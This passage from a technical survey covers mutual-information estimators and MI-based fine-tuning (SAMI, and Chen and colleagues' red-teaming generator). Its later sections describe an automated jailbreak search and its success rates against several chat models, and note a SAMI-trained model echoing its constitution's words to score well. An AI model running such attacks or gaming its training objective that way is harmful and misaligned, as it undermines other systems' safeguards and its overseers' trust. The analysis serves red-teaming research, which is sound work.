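Contrastive estimates avoid the explosion by giving the guesser a multiple-choice question. Take $K$ prompts and one response to each. For each response, the critic scores all $K$ prompts, and the $K-1$ that did not produce the response serve as negatives. The contrastive bound, often called InfoNCE, is

$$I(X;Y) \ge \ln K + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln g_i\right], \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp f(x_j,y_i)}$$

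Here $g_i$ is the probability that the guesser assigns to the true prompt among the $K$ candidates. The score is $\ln K$ if the guesser always assigns probability 1 to the true prompt, and zero if it always assigns equal probability to every candidate.

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the objective in 2018 with a derivation that relied on an approximation. Poole and colleagues first proved that it is a true lower bound, and Song and Ermon later gave another proof. Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*, apply it to text. They measure the information between parts of a sentence and train a text encoder, so their work involves no prompts or target models. They observe that when the candidates include every possible value, all equally likely, maximising the bound amounts to ordinary cross-entropy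 training, in which a model picks the right word from its whole vocabulary.

The best critic is $\ln p(y \mid x)$ plus any quantity that depends only on the response. A tester who can compute response log-likelihoods can therefore use the best critic without training one. Poole and colleagues also derive the bound directly for this case.

Draw $K$ prompts from the generator and pool their response distributions:

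$$m(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_j)$$

For any of these prompts,

$$\ln\frac{p(y \mid x_i)}{p(y)} = \ln\frac{p(y \mid x_i)}{m(y)} + \ln\frac{m(y)}{p(y)}$$

Now average over the responses to $x_i$, over the $K$ prompts, and over random draws of the prompts. The left side becomes $I(X;Y)$. For the last term, averaging over responses to all $K$ prompts is the same as averaging over responses drawn from $m$, so it becomes the KL divergence of $p$ from $m$, which cannot be negative. Dropping it gives

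$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y_i \mid x_j)}\right]$$

The formula falls short of the mutual information by exactly the dropped term, which measures how much the pool from $K$ sampled prompts differs from the pool over everything the generator writes. This term shrinks as $K$ grows. If the generator can write only $K$ prompts, all equally likely, and each appears once in the sample, then $m = p$ and the formula is exact.

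The ceiling exists because the denominator includes the true prompt's own term, $\frac{1}{K}p(y_i \mid x_i)$, and the other terms can't be negative. The fraction is therefore at most $K$, and its logarithm at most $\ln K$. This holds for each pair, so no batch can give an estimate above $\ln K$, whatever the true mutual information is. The same argument works for any critic, because $e^{f}$ is always positive.

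In the example with 1,000 prompts, a batch of 100 gives an estimate of about 4.5 nats on average, a little under $\ln 100$ because the same prompt sometimes appears twice. This estimate is 2.4 nats too low, but it is nearly the same every time, whereas the Donsker–Varadhan estimate was usually infinite.

Poole and colleagues compared trained critics on 20-dimensional Gaussians, tuning each method's settings and allowing batches of up to 512 pairs. The interpolated bound in the last row is their mixture of the contrastive and NWJ bounds. It has a higher ceiling of $\ln(K/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture.

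| True value (nats) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| NWJ | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Interpolated | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 |

The estimates in the contrastive row level off below $\ln 512 \approx 6.2$. The other estimates are closer to the true mutual information when it is high, but they vary more from batch to batch. Poole and colleagues found no method with both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small.

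In a different check, Song and Ermon estimated the mutual information between an image and its top rows, then repeated the measurement with two independent images side by side, which doubles the true value. When many rows were visible, the contrastive and MINE estimates hardly rose. An estimate near its limit can therefore fail to reflect a second source of information.

Raising the ceiling takes a lot of compute. With likelihoods as the critic, $K$ prompts and $K$ responses require $K^2$ scores, so a ceiling of 10 nats takes about 22,000 prompts and 485 million scored pairs. A trained critic can need less compute if it turns each prompt and each response into a vector separately and compares them with a dot product, because the network then runs only $2K$ times. A language model's likelihood cannot be split this way and has to be computed for each pair.

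In the conditional version, $K$ counts only the prompts that share a context. If 100 prompts are spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic has five, so the ceiling is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats rather than $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

### A worked example with three prompts

Take three prompts with one response each. Every response has a log-likelihood of −20 under its own prompt and −23 under each of the other two. For each response, the bound's term is

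$$\ln\frac{e^{-20}}{\frac{1}{3}\left(e^{-20} + 2e^{-23}\right)} = \ln 3 - \ln\left(1 + 2e^{-3}\right) \approx 1.10 - 0.09$$

which is 1.00 nats to two decimals, against a ceiling of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The guesser gives the true prompt a probability of about 91%.

Now suppose the mismatched log-likelihoods are −40, a further 17 nats lower, so the responses are far more specific to their prompts. The correction becomes $\ln(1 + 2e^{-20})$, about four billionths, and the result rises to 1.10, an increase of less than a tenth of a nat.

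For each response, only the differences between its log-likelihoods under different prompts matter. A long response with log-likelihoods of −220 and −223 still has a term of 1.00, because the common factor cancels. Implementations subtract the largest log-likelihood before exponentiating, since a computer rounds $e^{-1000}$ to zero. The effect of length does not cancel in comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which the two-sided contrast in the next section also includes.

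With real text, three nats is a small gap. If the wrong prompt lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.1 nats per token, it lowers the log-likelihood of a 300-token response by 30 nats. A batch of long responses can therefore reach the ceiling even when the prompts differ only trivially, which is called saturation. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) describe the same effect in training image encoders, in which once an encoder represents one difference that tells samples apart, representing others does little to improve the contrastive objective. Gradients also shrink near the ceiling, which a later section discusses.

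### An upper bound from the same scores

The scores that give the contrastive bound also give an upper bound, at no extra cost. For any distribution $q(y)$ over responses,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)}\right] = I(X;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big) \ge I(X;Y)$$

For pair $i$, use the average over the other $K-1$ prompts as $q$. Poole and colleagues call the result the leave-one-out upper bound:

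$$I(X;Y) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} p(y_i \mid x_j)}\right]$$

The upper bound differs from the lower bound only in leaving the true prompt out of the denominator, so the fraction has no maximum. In the three-prompt example, the other two prompts both give −23, so the upper value is $-20 - (-23) = 3$ nats.

| Mismatched log-likelihood | Lower bound | Upper bound |
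|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0 |
| −21 | 0.55 | 1 |
| −23 | 1.00 | 3 |
| −26 | 1.09 | 6 |
| −40 | 1.10 | 20 |

When the responses are hard to tell apart, the two values give a fairly narrow range for how much information the generator's full distribution carries. In the last row, they show only that three prompts are too few to measure it. Poole and colleagues likewise found that the upper bound has large bias and variance when the batch is too small.

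Both inequalities hold on average over random draws of prompts, but a single batch can violate them. Suppose the generator writes prompt A 99% of the time and prompt B 1% of the time, and each prompt gets its own distinct response. The true value is 0.056 nats. Most batches of two contain A twice and give zero for both bounds, which is too low for an upper bound. About one batch in fifty contains both prompts, and then the lower bound is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is far too high. Averaged over batches, the lower bound is 0.014 and the upper bound is infinite, so the averages bracket the true value, but too loosely to be very useful.

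One way past the $\ln K$ ceiling is to stop drawing the negatives blindly. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, combine a guesser with a critic:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(x_1,y)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(x_k,y)}}\right]$$

Here $x_1$ is the true prompt, and the guesser generates the other $K-1$ from the response. The first term is the Barber–Agakov bound. The second is at most $\ln K$ and reflects how well the critic distinguishes the true prompt from plausible guesses. The total reduces to the Barber–Agakov bound if the critic gives every pair the same score, and to the contrastive bound if the guesser ignores the response. If the first term is 6 nats and there are 64 candidates, the total could reach about 10.2 nats, while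 the contrastive bound alone could not exceed 4.2. The number of candidates needed for a tight result grows exponentially with the information the guesser missed, rather than with the whole mutual information.

When both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ are available, Brekelmans and colleagues use annealing to tighten the bounds. Their method moves samples in many small steps from the prior $p(x)$ towards the distribution of inputs that could have produced the response. Under idealised conditions, the gap between their upper and lower bounds is inversely proportional to the number of steps. Their experiments used image generators with continuous inputs. Text prompts would be harder, since there is no obvious way to change one a little at a time.

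### What a sample can certify

One might hope that a cleverer estimator would give a large, trustworthy lower bound from samples alone. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that none can. Let $B$ be any procedure that turns $N$ sampled pairs into a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution of pairs, $B$ is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for $N \ge 50$, whatever distribution the samples really come from, with probability at least 0.96

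$$B \le 2\ln N + 5$$

A thousand pairs can certify at most 18.8 nats, and a million pairs 32.6. Certifying 100 nats would take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ pairs.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy $H(X)$. A guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. Continuous variables reduce to this case by sorting their values into bins. McAllester and Stratos then show that a sample can't rule out an entropy much smaller than the true one.

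Suppose a tester draws $N = 1{,}000$ prompts and all are different. They might come from a generator with a practically endless supply of prompts, or from a substitute with a long but limited list. The substitute keeps the generator's $kN^2$ most probable prompts at their original probabilities and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another $kN^2$. Its list has at most $2kN^2$ entries, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. By the birthday-problem calculation, the chance of drawing any of the rarer prompts twice is only about $0.5/k$. When no rare prompt repeats, the sample shows the same pattern of repeats under the substitute as under the real generator. A method that assumes nothing about the prompts can use only that pattern, so in that case it cannot tell the two apart.

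If $B$ often exceeded $\ln 2kN^2$ for the real generator, it would do so about as often for the impostor, where a value that high is wrong, and this would violate its 99% guarantee. Setting $k = 34$ gives the theorem's probability of 0.96, and $\ln 68 \approx 4.2$ is below its constant of 5. For 1,000 samples, the impostor's list has 68 million prompts.

The theorem contradicts an earlier claim by Belghazi and colleagues that MINE could reach a given accuracy with a modest number of samples. McAllester and Stratos trace that claim to an error in its proof, which applied a standard inequality using the range of the critic's score instead of the range of the score's exponential. After the correction, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the largest score. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) proves error bounds for MINE-type estimators, but they require conditions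 on the distributions, so they aren't distribution-free.

The result is so strong because it assumes that the tester has only samples and that the guarantee must cover every distribution. It may not hold if either assumption is dropped. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the exponential sample requirement applies to methods that don't use known probabilities for either variable, and a tester whose generator is a language model knows $p(x)$.

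For example, a generator could ask the target to repeat a random 40-digit number, and the guesser could read the number off the response. Each prompt has probability $10^{-40}$, so each correct guess contributes about $40\ln 10 \approx 92$ nats to the Barber–Agakov bound. If the guesser reserves a thousandth of its probability for the generator's ordinary distribution, a wrong guess subtracts at most 6.9 nats. If all 1,000 guesses are right, the tester learns only that the target can copy numbers, but a standard confidence interval gives a lower bound of about 87 nats at 99% confidence. For the same number of pairs, the theorem's limit is 18.8 nats, and the contrastive bound cannot exceed 6.9 nats.

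McAllester and Stratos prove a second limit, which applies even when the joint distribution is known, if the marginals are still sampled. It concerns lower bounds on the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ when $p$ is fully known and $q$ is available only through $N$ samples. Their proof compares $q$ with a mixture that gives weight $1/N$ to $p$ and the rest to $q$. The divergence of $p$ from this mixture is at most $\ln N$, but with probability at least a quarter, all $N$ samples from the mixture come from its $q$ component and can't be distinguished from samples of $q$. A high-confidence lower bound therefore can't exceed $\ln N$ for $q$ either. In practice this resembles the contrastive case with known likelihoods, where the tester can score any pair but estimates the pooled distribution from a batch of prompts.

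### A difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos's own suggestion is to give up the guarantee. They fit one model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$, and subtract their average losses:

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(x \mid y)\big]$$

Each term is a cross-entropy, the ordinary loss in language modelling, and on average it is never lower than the entropy it estimates. The sampling error in each term falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the losses are bounded, even if the entropies are very large. But the difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low. If the first term is 5 nats too high and the second is 2 nats too high, $\hat I$ is 3 nats too high.

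They tested it on 128-dimensional Gaussians with 128 pairs per training step. They tuned each estimator's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known true value, so the results are best cases.

| True value (nats) | Contrastive | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

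The contrastive estimate cannot exceed $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$ nats. The difference-of-entropies estimate had an advantage because it used Gaussian models for Gaussian data, but a version with the wrong family of distributions did about as well. On real text, the estimates were 120 bits (83 nats) between related news articles and 55 bits (38 nats) between English sentences and their German translations. No one knows the true values. Shuffled pairs, which should give values close to zero, gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits, so the estimates can be off by a couple of bits.

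A tester can often recover a bound, because one of the two entropies may not need a model. If the generator's probabilities are available, $-\ln p(x)$ can replace the first loss. Only the second loss is then an overestimate, so the difference is the Barber–Agakov lower bound. If the target's response likelihoods are available, the tester can instead estimate $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. The likelihoods give $H(Y \mid X)$ directly, and a model $q(y)$ trained on the pooled responses overestimates $H(Y)$, so this difference is an upper bound.

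Poole and colleagues tried a related method on their Gaussians, using the known $p(y \mid x)$ and learning only $q(y)$, with a correction term that turns the upper bound into a lower one. It gave 10.0 nats when the true value was 10, while the contrastive bound with the same known likelihoods gave 4.8. Learning $q(y)$ is easy for a Gaussian, but for a language model's responses to all the inputs a generator might produce, $q(y)$ would have to be another language model, and any error in it would directly affect the estimate.

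## Fine-tuning with a matrix of prompts and responses

When the contrastive bound uses likelihoods as its critic, every response must be scored under every prompt, which gives a square matrix of scores. If each response is most likely under the prompt that produced it, the largest entry in every column lies on the diagonal. With access to the scoring model's weights, one can also train the model to raise the diagonal entries relative to the others.

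Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, train a model this way to follow written principles, and call the method SAMI. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, apply the same training to a model that writes test prompts. Neither method uses the mutual information between test prompts and a target model's responses as a training objective, although both use an estimator that would work for this.

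The test-generation objective keeps the target model fixed and searches for prompts. SAMI keeps the instructions fixed and trains the model that responds to them. If $A$ is the instruction, $Y$ the response and $C$ the user's query, SAMI raises $I(A;Y \mid C)$. (Fränken and colleagues use different letters, with $C$ for the instruction and $X$ for the query.)

### How SAMI works

Fränken and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a pretrained model already responds slightly differently under different principles, and that training can strengthen this connection without any human ratings or example answers. Their procedure has five steps:

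1. A language model, the principle writer, writes a few principles and an opposite for each. For dialogue, one principle asks for detailed and insightful answers, and its opposite asks for vague ones. A constitution contains one version of each principle, so two principles with their opposites make four constitutions.
2. For each user query, draw two constitutions and have the model write one response under each.
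3. Compute the log-likelihood of each response under each constitution.
4. Normalise the resulting matrix in both directions, so that each column and, separately, each row becomes a set of probabilities.
5. Train the model to bring those probabilities closer to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

For example, the log-likelihoods for one query might be:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
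|---|---|---|
| Constitution 1 | −40 | −41 |
| Constitution 2 | −41 | −40 |

Normalising the first column gives a 73% probability that response 1 came from constitution 1. Normalising the first row gives a 73% probability that constitution 1 produced response 1 rather than response 2. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and subtracting it from $\ln 2$ gives a bound of 0.38 nats. If training widens each gap from 1 nat to 3, the probabilities rise to 95% and the bound to 0.64.

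With $K$ constitutions per query, and leaving the query out of the notation, the full objective is the average of the two directions:

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_j \mid a_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \pi(y_k \mid a_j)} + \ln\frac{\pi(y_j \mid a_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \pi(y_j \mid a_k)}\right]$$

The first fraction compares different responses under one constitution (a row of the matrix), and the second compares different constitutions for one response (a column). Fränken and colleagues combine the two because they expect this to be more stable, as in earlier work on matching images with captions.

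The model being trained affects this objective both by generating the responses and by scoring them. SAMI treats the generated responses as fixed text, so the gradient changes only the probabilities the model assigns to them. The procedure then repeats with new responses from the updated model. Each of the three iterations restarts training from the original weights to limit how far the model can drift.

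The three training iterations take only two, four and six gradient steps on batches of 128 queries, or 1,536 training examples in all. Fränken and colleagues kept training short because too much can make the model write gibberish. They also tried a KL penalty, but it did not help in initial tests.

### What SAMI achieved

For dialogue, Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with principles that Claude Opus wrote and the researchers shortened by hand. They tested it on 250 queries from each half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. One half contains requests for help, and the other, the harmlessness set, includes many requests that a model should decline. GPT-4 judged which of two responses better fitted the constitution that asks for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

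They also trained Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B to summarise Reddit posts according to principles of concision and comprehensiveness. The table gives win rates after three iterations.

| Model trained | Task | Principle writer | Wins against its own base model | Wins against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Helpful queries | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | Harmlessness set | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
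| Mistral 7B | Summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | Summaries | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Summaries | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The gains over the base models are large for twelve gradient steps, and a weak principle writer did about as well as a strong one. The results are closer against Mistral 7B Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. With 250 queries, the standard error is about three percentage points, so 54% is consistent with no difference and 57% is only modest evidence of a difference.

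The objective rewards responses that reveal their constitution, and a model can achieve this by repeating the constitution's words. The dialogue constitution calls for "detailed and insightful" responses. When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model introduced "a detailed and insightful recipe" but gave nearly the same recipe as the base model. When asked for an actor's email address, it replied that providing one was not within the scope of its constitution. These individual examples do not show how often this happened.

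The objective also rewards the model equally for following a principle or its opposite. Two of the four dialogue constitutions tell the model to answer every request directly and disregard ethics and law, and following them is rewarded as much as following the harmless ones. The win rates cover only the desirable constitution, so they do not show how the trained model behaves under the others.

Before training, the estimated lower bound for Mistral 7B was 1.27 on helpful queries and 1.91 on the harmlessness set, and it rose with each iteration. Fränken and colleagues give no unit. The formula would naturally be read as giving nats, but 1.91 nats is above the maximum, which is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats with two constitutions per query, as in training, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats with all four. If the values were in bits, both would be below the four-constitution maximum of 2 bits, and they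 would equal 0.88 and 1.32 nats. In nats, 1.91 would require at least seven constitutions or some change to the formula, such as adding the two directions instead of averaging them.

If the unit is bits, the untrained model's bound was already at 95% of its maximum on the harmlessness set, yet the model lost 77% of its comparisons with the trained model. For summaries under the weaker writer's principles, the starting bounds were 0.10 for Mistral 7B and 0.19 for Mixtral 8x7B, and the win rates were similar. The starting bound was therefore a poor predictor of how much training would help.

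All these figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding adds no randomness, so $H(Y \mid A, C)$ is zero. Sampled responses could reveal less about the model's instructions.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) compares SAMI with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Govande first had Llama 3.1 8B write its own training data, as in the original method, but the base model's responses gave too weak a signal, so the instruction-tuned version wrote the data instead. GPT-4 then preferred the SAMI model to the DPO model in 57.5% of comparisons of how well they followed principles. When GPT-4 wasn't shown the principles, it preferred each model about equally often.

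Govande also tested SAMI on grade-school mathematics, with one principle asking for step-by-step reasoning and another for LaTeX formatting. SAMI raised Mistral 7B's single-attempt accuracy by 1.1%, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses raised it by 3.2%. Govande suspects SAMI did worse because it gives both principles equal weight, although formatting does little for accuracy. A tester would face the same problem, because the objective would give differences that do not matter as much weight as those that do.

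*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) adds a SAMI-style term to reinforcement learning on a one-billion-parameter model, so that the model's written reasoning reflects a broadcaster's editorial principles. Before training, it also uses contrastive estimates to choose principles that are likely to work well. The model improved by 12 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by 7 points on a set of hard science questions. The method also penalizes changes in the model's internal representations, so these gains can't be attributed to the SAMI-style term alone.

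### Why contrasting over responses distorts length

Response length mostly cancels when the objective compares the likelihoods of one response under several constitutions. When it compares several responses under one constitution, long responses usually have far lower likelihoods than short ones, however well they fit, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one.

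Suppose the only two instructions are "be brief" and "be detailed", and the log-likelihoods are:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Be brief | −20 | −230 |
| Be detailed | −23 | −200 |

Each response is more likely under its own instruction, so the column half of the objective comes to 0.67 nats out of a possible 0.69. In the top row, the short response scores higher under "be brief", as it should. In the bottom row, however, the short response still scores 177 nats higher than the long one, so the term for "be detailed" is $\ln 2 - 177 \approx -176$. The row half averages −88, and the whole objective is −44. This is a valid lower bound on the mutual information but an uninformative one, because mutual information is never negative.

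The row half is valid because the contrastive bound holds for any critic. It is loose because the log-likelihood is the wrong critic for this direction. When the candidates are responses, the best critic is

$$f^*(a,y) = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid a)}{p(y)}$$

plus any quantity that depends only on the instruction. Down a column, every candidate has the same $p(y)$, so leaving it out changes nothing. Along a row, $p(y)$ differs between candidates and has to stay in. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) derives the same ratio for predicting later observations from earlier ones, and *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) also describes the contrastive method as estimating it.

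Fränken and colleagues present the row formula as the contrastive bound with an optimal critic, citing Poole and colleagues. But the formula Poole and colleagues derive for known likelihoods compares one response under different inputs, which is the column direction. For the log-likelihood to be optimal along a row as well, all the candidate responses must have the same overall probability.

In the example, $p(y)$ is just the average of each column's two likelihoods, and its logarithm is about −20.6 for the short response and −200.7 for the long one. Subtracting these values gives:

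| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Be brief | 0.6 | −29.3 |
| Be detailed | −2.4 | 0.7 |

The row half is now 0.67 nats, the same as the column half. With many possible instructions, two columns of a small batch would give only a rough estimate of $p(y)$, and the corrected value might no longer be a guaranteed bound.

*STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, uses a different critic. It scores each response by how much likelier it has become since training began:

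$$r(a,y) = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid a)}$$

Before training, the two models are identical, so every response scores zero and long responses start at no disadvantage. But unlike $p(y)$, the reference likelihood depends on the instruction, so dividing by it also removes everything the model had already learned about that instruction. In the example, the estimate would start at zero even though the instructions can be identified almost perfectly from the responses. This critic is therefore better suited to training than to measuring a fixed model.

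SAMI's row half would train a model to write short responses if the objective were used as a reward for the responses the model writes. For example, cutting the long response in half, to log-likelihoods of −100 and −115, would raise its row term by 100 nats.

SAMI changes only the likelihoods of responses that have already been written. In the row for "be detailed", almost all the probability is on the short response, so the update makes the long response more likely and the short one less likely, at nearly full strength. The rest of the matrix is already close to its goal and contributes almost nothing to the update. In this example, training therefore makes the model write longer responses when asked for detail.

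The column term can also favour longer responses, because small differences per token add up. With a difference of 0.1 nats per token, the column term is 0.38 nats for a 10-token response and 0.69 nats for a 50-token response.

In Fränken and colleagues' experiments, responses grew longer on both sets of dialogue queries and shorter on summaries. They attribute the growth to the column normalisation, comparing it to a known length bias in DPO, and the shorter summaries to the principles, which ask for concision. To correct the dialogue win rates for length, they split the responses into those longer than the base model's and the rest, then averaged the two groups' win rates. Without the correction, the later win rates against the base model were higher.

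Other parts of the setup probably contributed. The dialogue training data excluded responses that began with "I'm sorry", which tend to be short. When writing summaries before this training, Mistral 7B sometimes got stuck, and in one published example it repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space. Training that stopped such loops would lower the average length without making ordinary summaries shorter. All the length data come from training on both halves together, so we can't tell from them what either half does alone.

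The imbalance in length was especially large in Govande's mathematics experiment because, to sharpen the contrast, Govande kept only pairs in which the step-by-step response was at least three times as long as the concise one. For almost any such pair, the row half would favour the concise response under both instructions.

The length effect also makes the reported bounds harder to interpret. If log-likelihoods are summed over whole responses, a length difference of a few dozen tokens is enough to pull the two-sided value far below zero. Fränken and colleagues report only positive values, which suggests that the calculation differed from the printed formula, for instance by using only the columns or by averaging the log-likelihood per token.

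### The same objective in a test generator

Chen and colleagues fine-tune Mistral 7B Instruct before using it as the generator in a search for prompts that make a target misbehave. The generator mainly writes new candidate prompts, although they call it a "world model", which suggests that it predicts the target's behaviour.

The generator receives a query and an instruction about style, which they call an action. The actions combine pairs of six style words: concise, redundant, coherent, fragmented, precise and ambiguous. Chen and colleagues then write the training objective as

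$$\max_{\pi}\; I(Y;A \mid X) + \alpha B(Y)$$

where $B(Y)$ is a measure of textual variety and $\alpha$ is a weight. The symbols look like those of the test-generation objective but stand for different things.

| | What varies | What it should influence | What stays fixed | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-generation objective | Test prompt, $X$ | Target's response, $Y$ | Context, $C$ | Generator |
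| Fränken and colleagues | Constitution, their $C$ | Model's own response, $Y$ | User query, their $X$ | Model that writes the responses |
| Chen and colleagues | Style instruction, $A$ | Generator's own output, their $Y$ | Query, their $X$ | Generator |

In the notation of the first row, Chen and colleagues maximise $I(A;X \mid C)$, the information between an instruction and the prompt that the generator writes from it. This objective does not include the models under test. Chen and colleagues' description is easy to misread because they call $Y$ the "responses" and at one point call the generator the "target language model", meaning the model they are about to fine-tune.

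The instruction can be easy to recognise in the prompt without affecting the target's response, as in the earlier example of codes that select languages.

Chen and colleagues report one preliminary measurement involving a model's responses. They compare the mutual information between inputs and outputs for safe requests and for harmful variants of those requests, and conclude that harmful patterns strongly affect the output. They use this finding to motivate the fine-tuning, but they train on the mutual information between instructions and the generator's outputs.

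The fine-tuning settings match SAMI's, including twelve gradient steps and two instructions per query. With two instructions, the bound cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or 1 bit. Yet Chen and colleagues plot it on an axis that runs to 8, and describe a substantial rise in the final iteration. Reaching 8 nats would take at least 2,981 instructions per query, and reaching 8 bits would take at least 256. Even if the evaluation compared all nine style combinations they report results for, the bound could not exceed 2.2 nats, or 3.2 bits. The plotted quantity can't be the bound in their formula unless the evaluation used far more instructions than the training did. The upward trend may still mean that the instructions became easier to recognise, but the size of the change has no clear meaning.

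The weight $\alpha$ is also unclear. In the formula, setting it to 0 removes the diversity term, and setting it to 1 gives that term its full weight. The accompanying text describes the reverse, with values near 1 favouring mutual information and values near 0 favouring diversity. That description would fit a different formula:

$$\alpha\, I(Y;A \mid X) + (1-\alpha)\,B(Y)$$

The table of training settings leaves this unclear, because it gives no value for the weight and uses its letter for the learning rate. The printed algorithm minimises only the contrastive loss, with no diversity term. Adding one would take an extra mechanism, since the diversity scores are computed from finished text and gradients can't pass through them to the generator's parameters in the usual way.

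$B(Y)$ consists of two scores. The first, SelfBLEU, counts the short word sequences a text shares with the others in its set, and the second uses the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. The appendix inverts both so that higher values mean more variety. Across the nine style combinations, SelfBLEU scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 and embedding scores from 0.70 to 0.74. Chen and colleagues call this diversity superior, but the grids include no other model for comparison.

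Both scores rose during the three iterations. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator learns to find test cases "that elicit increasingly diverse responses". But the scores compare the generator's outputs with one another, so they don't measure how the targets respond.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 also judged how often the generator followed its style instructions on requests from the helpful half of HH-RLHF. Across style combinations, the rate ranged from 75% to 94% according to GPT-4 and from 71% to 94% according to Claude. These rates are more closely related to the objective than the diversity scores are, because instructions are easier to recognise from the generator's output when it follows them. But Chen and colleagues don't report these rates for the generator before fine-tuning.

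### Success rates and the ablation

Chen and colleagues tested the complete system on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with a classifier that detects successful attacks. The system's attacks succeeded 90.0% of the time against Vicuna 7B, 30.5% against Llama 2 7B, 45.1% against GPT-4 Turbo and 4.7% against Claude 2.1. In their own results, an earlier automated method, TAP, did slightly better on GPT-4 Turbo, at 45.6%, although they say their system beat every other method on all the commercial models. A method that uses the target's gradients also did slightly better on Llama 2 7B, at 31.3%.

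The tested models date from around 2023 and were already old when the paper appeared in 2025, so these rates don't indicate how current models would perform.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on Vicuna 7B to find out which parts matter. PAIR, in the table below, is another automated method that uses a language model to rewrite prompts.

| System | Success rate | Average queries |
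|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 90.0% | 14.1 |
| Without fine-tuning | 51.8% | 25.4 |
| Without the search reward | 10.0% | 45.4 |
| Without the search | 0.0% | – |
| TAP | 67.5% | 16.8 |
| PAIR | 65.6% | 20.7 |

Fine-tuning made a large difference. Without it, the system did worse than TAP and PAIR and needed more queries than either. But under the stated objective, removing fine-tuning removes both the mutual-information term and the diversity term, so the difference can't be credited to either one alone. If Chen and colleagues instead followed their printed algorithm exactly, training had no diversity term, and the comparison measures only the effect of the contrastive loss.

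Even then, the gain might come from the practice fine-tuning gives the generator at rewriting queries in particular styles, rather than from the contrast between instructions. If so, plain supervised training on the same outputs might have helped as much. This is a serious possibility because supervised training did better than SAMI in Govande's mathematics results. A clearer test would compare five generators: one without fine-tuning, one trained by ordinary supervised learning, and three trained for mutual information alone, diversity alone, and both.

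The ablation also measures only how often attacks succeed and how many queries they take. A generator that found one reliable weakness in Vicuna and reworded it for every request could score the same on both measures as one that found many different weaknesses. To distinguish the two cases, Chen and colleagues would have to compare the target's responses with and without fine-tuning.

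## Latent codes, per-sample rewards and preference pairs

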